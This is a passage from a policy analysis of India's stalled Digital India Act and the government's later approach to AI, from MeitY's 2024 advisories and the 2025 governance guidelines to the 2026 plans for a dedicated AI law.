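On 24 March 2023, fifteen days after the Bengaluru presentation, Chandrasekhar answered a written question from Sulata Deo, a member of the Rajya Sabha (the upper house). She had asked about the status of the bill, which she said had been due in the winter session, and when the public could comment. He replied in *Digital India Bill* (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, 2023) that the government had published no draft. Once it had drawn up a proposal, he said, it would publish the text for comment before taking it to the Cabinet. He gave no date and did not mention the slides.

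This answer is fair as a matter of procedure. The consultation policy, as Chandrasekhar described it, requires a ministry to publish a bill before it goes to the Cabinet, but sets no deadline for a bill that never gets that far. MeitY could therefore withhold a finished draft indefinitely without breaking the policy. The IFF was in effect objecting that the requirement to publish applies too late in the process.

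The ministry was less forthcoming in July. Vivek Tankha, another member of the Rajya Sabha, asked for the main provisions of the bill and whether it would regulate fact-checkers. Chandrasekhar replied in *Provisions of Digital India Bill and Data Protection Bill* (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, 2023) that no draft had been published and that these questions "do not arise". Yet the ministry had shown the public a ten-part index of the act in March, and less than four weeks before this reply, an official had blamed the delay on consultations about fact-checking.

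The government's broader defence was that it was consulting unusually early. Chandrasekhar wrote on social media that the Bengaluru consultation was the "1st time in history of India" that consultation on a new law had begun with its goals and design principles, LatestLY's *Govt Held First Public Consultation on Proposed Digital India Act* reported. Officials made a similar claim in Lokmat Times' *Minister holds consultations on proposed Digital India Bill* (2023). MeitY had already said it would discuss the core tenets first and release a draft later, according to Inc42's *Will Begin Consultations On Basic Tenets Of Digital India Bill*. But when a member asked in July 2022 whether it would set up an expert committee to suggest the new law, the ministry answered "No, Sir" (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, *New Law Relating to Information Technology and Data Protection*,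 2022).

### Why nobody could test the AI clause

Early consultation can help with the largest choices. A ministry that has not drafted a clause has little to defend, so participants may still persuade it that a chatbot is not an intermediary, or that the Reserve Bank should supervise lending models. Officials are usually much less willing to reopen such questions once they have negotiated a text with other departments.

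Lawyers test a clause by applying its words to particular cases, but the proposal on high-risk AI had no operative wording. After two consultations, people still disagreed about which systems it covered. The Leaflet understood "high risk" systems to include those that create deepfakes, while Khaitan & Co had listed sectors. The "no-go" areas that Chandrasekhar had promised in Mumbai were no clearer. Business Standard's article on the expected draft described them as areas where AI might harm users, which could cover almost any use of AI.

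Some AI developers had reason to comment on the act but could not tell whether to object, because they did not know how it would define high-risk AI. A definition by sector that included healthcare might have required testing for a program that reminds patients of their appointments, but not for a face-swapping app. A definition based on whether a system could seriously harm users would probably have reversed those results. Developers could not estimate their costs either, because MeitY had not said whether a failed test would stop a release.

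Advocates of stricter rules had the same difficulty. *Transparency Must be a Cornerstone of the Digital India Act* (Sheikh, 2024) argued that the act should cover algorithms that decide on welfare benefits or recognise faces, as well as those that recommend videos. It also called for definitions of "algorithm" that fit each setting, with examples. These requests were sensible, but Sheikh could not check whether MeitY's draft already met them.

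The lack of a published text also weakened the critics' arguments. Index warned that ending safe harbour could lead to a "near total privatisation of censorship". There were some grounds for this fear, as The Leaflet quotes Chandrasekhar telling Business Standard that he wanted to consider removing section 79's protection "completely". But this was a proposal in an interview, and some lawyers expected safe harbour to survive in a narrower form. The government could dismiss such warnings as speculation because it had withheld the draft that would have shown whether they were right.

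In April 2024, Sheikh asked the government to publish at least a timetable, arguing that the government should be as open as it wanted platforms to be. He also warned that a published bill could still get very little debate. The Lok Sabha had passed the data protection bill in 52 minutes, with nine members taking part. After the election, Index reported that the government still intended to go ahead with the Digital India Act. Index also prepared to help Indian campaigners respond to a draft. In November, Avasarala and Phillips found it unclear when a draft would appear.

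## What India did instead, 2024 to 2026

On 1 March 2024, MeitY issued a two-page advisory telling online platforms to get the government's permission before offering certain AI models to Indian users. The advisory set out how MeitY expected companies to meet their existing duties. It came less than three months after Chandrasekhar conceded that the Digital India Act would probably have to wait for the election.

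### The permission requirement of March 2024

The immediate cause was an answer from Gemini, Google's chatbot, to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The answer mentioned accusations against him, and a user of X posted screenshots of it. Storyboard18 reported that Chandrasekhar called the answer a potential violation of Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules of 2021, which covers the kinds of content that platforms must tell users not to post. A general election was also close, and the government had stepped up its efforts against deepfakes and misinformation, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

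One official told Mohanty and Sahu that the advisory resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. This would fit their account of a divided government, but officials have an obvious motive to disown an unpopular notice.

The permission requirement in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) applied to "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, but the document defined neither term. The requirement covered large language models and generative AI, but also "software(s) or algorithm(s)" in general. Read literally, it would have required a shopping site to get permission to try a new way of sorting its search results.

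The advisory also set duties for AI that platforms had fully tested. Platforms had to make sure that their systems permitted no bias, discrimination or threat to elections. If their software could make material usable as a deepfake or misinformation, MeitY advised them to attach a permanent label or identifier to that material so that its creator could be traced. Platforms were to comply immediately and report to the ministry within 15 days.

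### Chandrasekhar's exemption for startups

Startups complained that only very large companies had the resources for the testing and the wait for approval. On 4 March Chandrasekhar replied on X that the permission requirement was only for large platforms and "will not apply to startups", as The Wire (2024) reported. He described permission as an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers could otherwise sue. Vaishnaw then told reporters that the advisory would apply to social media platforms but not to those working in healthcare or agriculture, and that it was not a "regulatory framework".

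These explanations raised new problems. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, asked what law allowed the government to protect a platform that had broken the law, and why startups should be denied the insurance if it was worth having. The IT Act and its rules also don't define "platform". The nearest legal category is a "significant social media intermediary". The lawyer Tripathy (2024) explains in *Analysis* that this is a service with 5 million registered users in India that mainly lets them interact with one another. If Chandrasekhar meant this category, he had exempted Gemini, the chatbot that prompted the advisory, because its users mainly interact with a machine.

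The posts had no legal force, and Tripathy thought all intermediaries should follow the revised advisory until the ministry formally clarified its scope.

### Why a notice was quick but legally weak

MeitY needed only one official's signature to issue the advisory, but to pass the Digital India Act it would have had to publish a draft, take comments, persuade the Cabinet and get a bill through both houses of Parliament. The advisory could take effect at once because it relied on duties that platforms already had under the IT Act and the 2021 rules, and on their fear of losing safe harbour if they neglected those duties.

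MeitY had used the same method in an advisory of 26 December 2023, which reminded platforms of their duties on prohibited content. In a February answer published by the Rajya Sabha (2024), the government said that platforms would breach the IT Rules if they failed to observe the due diligence described in the advisory.

This reasoning justifies reminding platforms of existing duties, but not creating new ones. As Sinha and IAPP point out, an advisory is not binding by itself. Suppose a platform had launched an untested chatbot without permission and the chatbot had produced nothing unlawful. The platform would have ignored MeitY's notice, but it is hard to say which rule it would have broken. If users had instead used the chatbot to make a forged video and then shared it, the existing rules would have applied whether or not the platform had permission.

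Tripathy considers the permission clause arguably an overreach, because it aimed to create an AI licensing system that the IT Act did not authorise. Companies would also have found it hard to comply, because MeitY did not explain how to apply or what information to submit, and India had no testing standard or recognised laboratories for judging whether a model was reliable. The ministry had promised a "quality testing framework" for high-risk AI in its March 2023 slides, but had not built one when it introduced the permission requirement a year later.

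A notice can change what companies do even if its legal force is doubtful. A large platform carries millions of posts that might get it sued, so it has little reason to risk its safe harbour to find out whether an advisory is binding. But some of the rules behind the advisory were themselves in doubt. Sinha counted 17 petitions in Indian courts challenging the constitutionality of the 2021 rules.

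### The revision of 15 March

MeitY replaced the advisory after two weeks, presumably because of industry concerns, according to the law firm AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). The new version dropped the two most burdensome demands and kept most of the rest.

| Requirement | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission for under-tested or unreliable AI | Yes | No |
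| Report to MeitY within 15 days | Yes | No |
| Warning that such AI's output may be unreliable | Yes | Yes |
| No bias, discrimination or threat to elections through AI | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent identifier on possible deepfakes and misinformation | Yes | Yes |

Some of the remaining duties were hard to meet. Tripathy notes that most Indian languages have gendered nouns, so a method for reducing gender bias in English may not work in them, and that some biases appear only once people use a system in a particular setting. Nobody can guarantee that a language model will never show bias. Tripathy also expected the advisory to affect developers that were not intermediaries, because platforms would demand audits and promises of compensation in their contracts. A small company that supplied a chatbot to a large platform might have borne much of the cost, despite Chandrasekhar's assurance to startups.

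The revised advisory was still in force in November 2024, according to Mohanty and Sahu.

### Chandrasekhar's departure and the turn to guidelines

The Digital India Act lost its main advocate in June 2024. Chandrasekhar stood for the Lok Sabha in Thiruvananthapuram, Kerala, and lost to Shashi Tharoor of the Indian National Congress by 16,077 votes, according to the Election Commission of India's *General Election to Parliamentary Constituencies* (2024). His term in the upper house had ended in April, and he left office on 9 June. Jitin Prasada succeeded him as Minister of State at MeitY, while Vaishnaw stayed on as the cabinet minister.

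By November MeitY was considering whether to amend the IT Act, which Mohanty and Sahu say would take less time than adopting the Digital India Act. Meanwhile it worked on guidance that needed no legislation. A sub-committee it had set up in 2023 wrote a report on AI governance, which the ministry published for comment in January 2025. *MeitY extends deadline for public comments* (Nagar, 2025) reported that the ministry moved the deadline from 27 January to 27 February after people asked for more time. MeitY thus consulted the public on the text of non-binding recommendations, though it had never consulted them on a text of the Digital India Act.

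In July 2025 MeitY appointed a new drafting committee, which turned this work into the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), released that November. The committee concluded that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" on the current assessment of risks. It wanted sectoral regulators to govern applications of AI and the government to leave the underlying technology alone, a position close to the one Chandrasekhar took in Mumbai in 2023. One of its seven principles, adapted from a report for the Reserve Bank of India, is "Innovation over Restraint".

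### How the guidelines treat high-risk AI

The committee also left high-risk AI undefined, recommending that India develop its own system for classifying risks based on evidence of harm. It suggested a national database of AI incidents to supply that evidence. Companies could report their own failures to it confidentially and without fear of penalties. In the meantime, they would follow voluntary standards proportionate to the risk. Low-risk applications might need only transparency reports and a way for people to complain, while high-risk ones in sectors such as health or finance might need "additional safeguards". Regulators could later make some of these measures compulsory.

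This method can miss dangers that are rare or new. A database of past incidents will contain many deepfakes and perhaps some biased hiring tools, but little about the loss of control over AI systems, which the committee itself lists as a main category of risk. For such dangers, the committee recommended human oversight at critical decision points, and automatic checks such as circuit breakers where software acts too fast for people to supervise, as in high-speed trading.

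The guidelines would only slightly help loan applicants unfairly rejected by a bank's AI model. The committee wanted organisations that deploy AI to offer accessible complaint procedures, and it mentioned audits to detect bias. But it left enforcement in finance to the Reserve Bank, and it noted without objection that the Reserve Bank's committee had called for a "tolerant" stance towards first-time or one-off errors. It did not take up the right against automated decision-making that MeitY had proposed in 2023.

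The guidelines are more definite about the IT Act. The committee observed that the act defines an intermediary broadly enough to include cyber cafes, but does not make clear how the definition applies to systems that generate their own content. It thought section 79's immunity "would not be applicable to many types of AI systems", since they create or modify what they deliver. This is a better reading of the law than MeitY's March 2023 slide, which listed AI as a type of intermediary. The committee asked the government to amend the act to state how the law classifies AI systems, what duties developers and deployers have, and who is liable when something goes wrong.

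In *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, Sinha (2025) argued that the committee relied on industry to regulate itself, said little about accountability, and blamed weak enforcement of existing laws without offering much to improve it. The committee gave specific treatment only to deepfakes, a politically sensitive subject, and largely left alone controversial uses such as facial recognition in public services. Sinha suspected that the main purpose was to have a framework to show at the AI summit that India was to host in February 2026.

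Much of this criticism is fair because the guidelines are not binding, but "nothing" is too strong. The committee identified a real gap in section 79, and some of its other examples are quite specific. For instance, it pointed out that AI models for reading medical scans could reveal a foetus's sex and so enable unlawful sex selection, and it asked for a review of the law on prenatal diagnosis.

S. Krishnan, the Secretary of MeitY (its top civil servant), described a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation" when he introduced the guidelines, Sinha reports. In December 2025 he said India should avoid a new AI law unless one was necessary. MediaNama reported at the time that the Digital India Act had stalled.

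### Binding rules on AI-generated content

The government made some binding law on AI in this period by amending the rules under the IT Act. An amendment on labelling AI-generated content came into force on 20 February 2026. MeitY had asked for something similar in both of its March 2024 advisories, but those lacked legal force. The labelling rule is binding because the IT Act authorises the government to make rules for intermediaries.

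Labels are a limited remedy. The 2025 committee acknowledged that malicious actors can get around them. Labels also do nothing about automated decisions on loans or welfare benefits, where there is no content to label.

MeitY published further draft rules in March 2026, and the IFF objected that the ministry had allowed too little time for comments. The ministry was now making policy on AI-generated content through executive rules under the Information Technology Act, much as critics had feared it would under the Digital India Act.

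### The plan for an AI law

In June 2026 Vaishnaw said that AI needed its own law because the IT Act dated from another era. Chandrasekhar had made nearly the same argument in 2022 for replacing the whole act. Vaishnaw's conclusion was narrower, but it reversed what he had told Parliament in April 2023, that the government was not considering a law on AI. In July Krishnan announced that drafting was under way, seven months after saying that India should avoid such a law unless it was necessary.

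The reversal does not strictly contradict the guidelines. The committee had based its conclusion on the risks as they stood in 2025 and had listed "draft new laws" among its long-term tasks, though the reversal came within eight months.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. He wanted it to focus on safety and called deepfakes a nuisance that could cause huge problems in society, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He also expected industry to take the main responsibility for managing AI's risks. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) listed user harm, a term of Chandrasekhar's that had outlasted his time in office and his bill, among the paper's subjects.

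The consultation paper was to be the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). The 2025 committee had used this term to mean building legal requirements into the technology itself. For example, an image generator might add a hidden identifier to every picture, so that its maker automatically complied with a labelling rule. This approach suits rules that a machine can check, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a bank has treated an applicant fairly, because people first have to agree on what fairness requires.

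Vaishnaw went further at a conference in New Delhi on 23 October, saying that AI's risks now warranted a law, but he was vaguer about the date. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that the government would consult citizens and industry in the coming weeks. According to a headline in Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam-language newspaper, a draft would soon be out, though a consultation paper need not include a draft law.

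Unlike the much broader Digital India Act, an AI law of this kind would not replace the IT Act. The other changes under discussion in late 2026, such as the narrower safe harbour that officials described in November, would only amend it. The government seems to have given up on replacing the IT Act for now.

The month Vaishnaw had allowed for the consultation paper ended on 8 November. On 6 December Hindustan Times reported that the paper was delayed and that MeitY attributed this to developments in advanced AI models, amid global concern over AI and encryption. The ministry may well have needed to rethink a paper on safety if the risks had changed while officials were writing it. But AI had been advancing quickly before October too, and it is likely to keep changing while the ministry works on the paper. A consultation paper is also relatively easy to publish in such conditions, since the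 ministry can use it to ask about new risks without deciding how the law should treat them.
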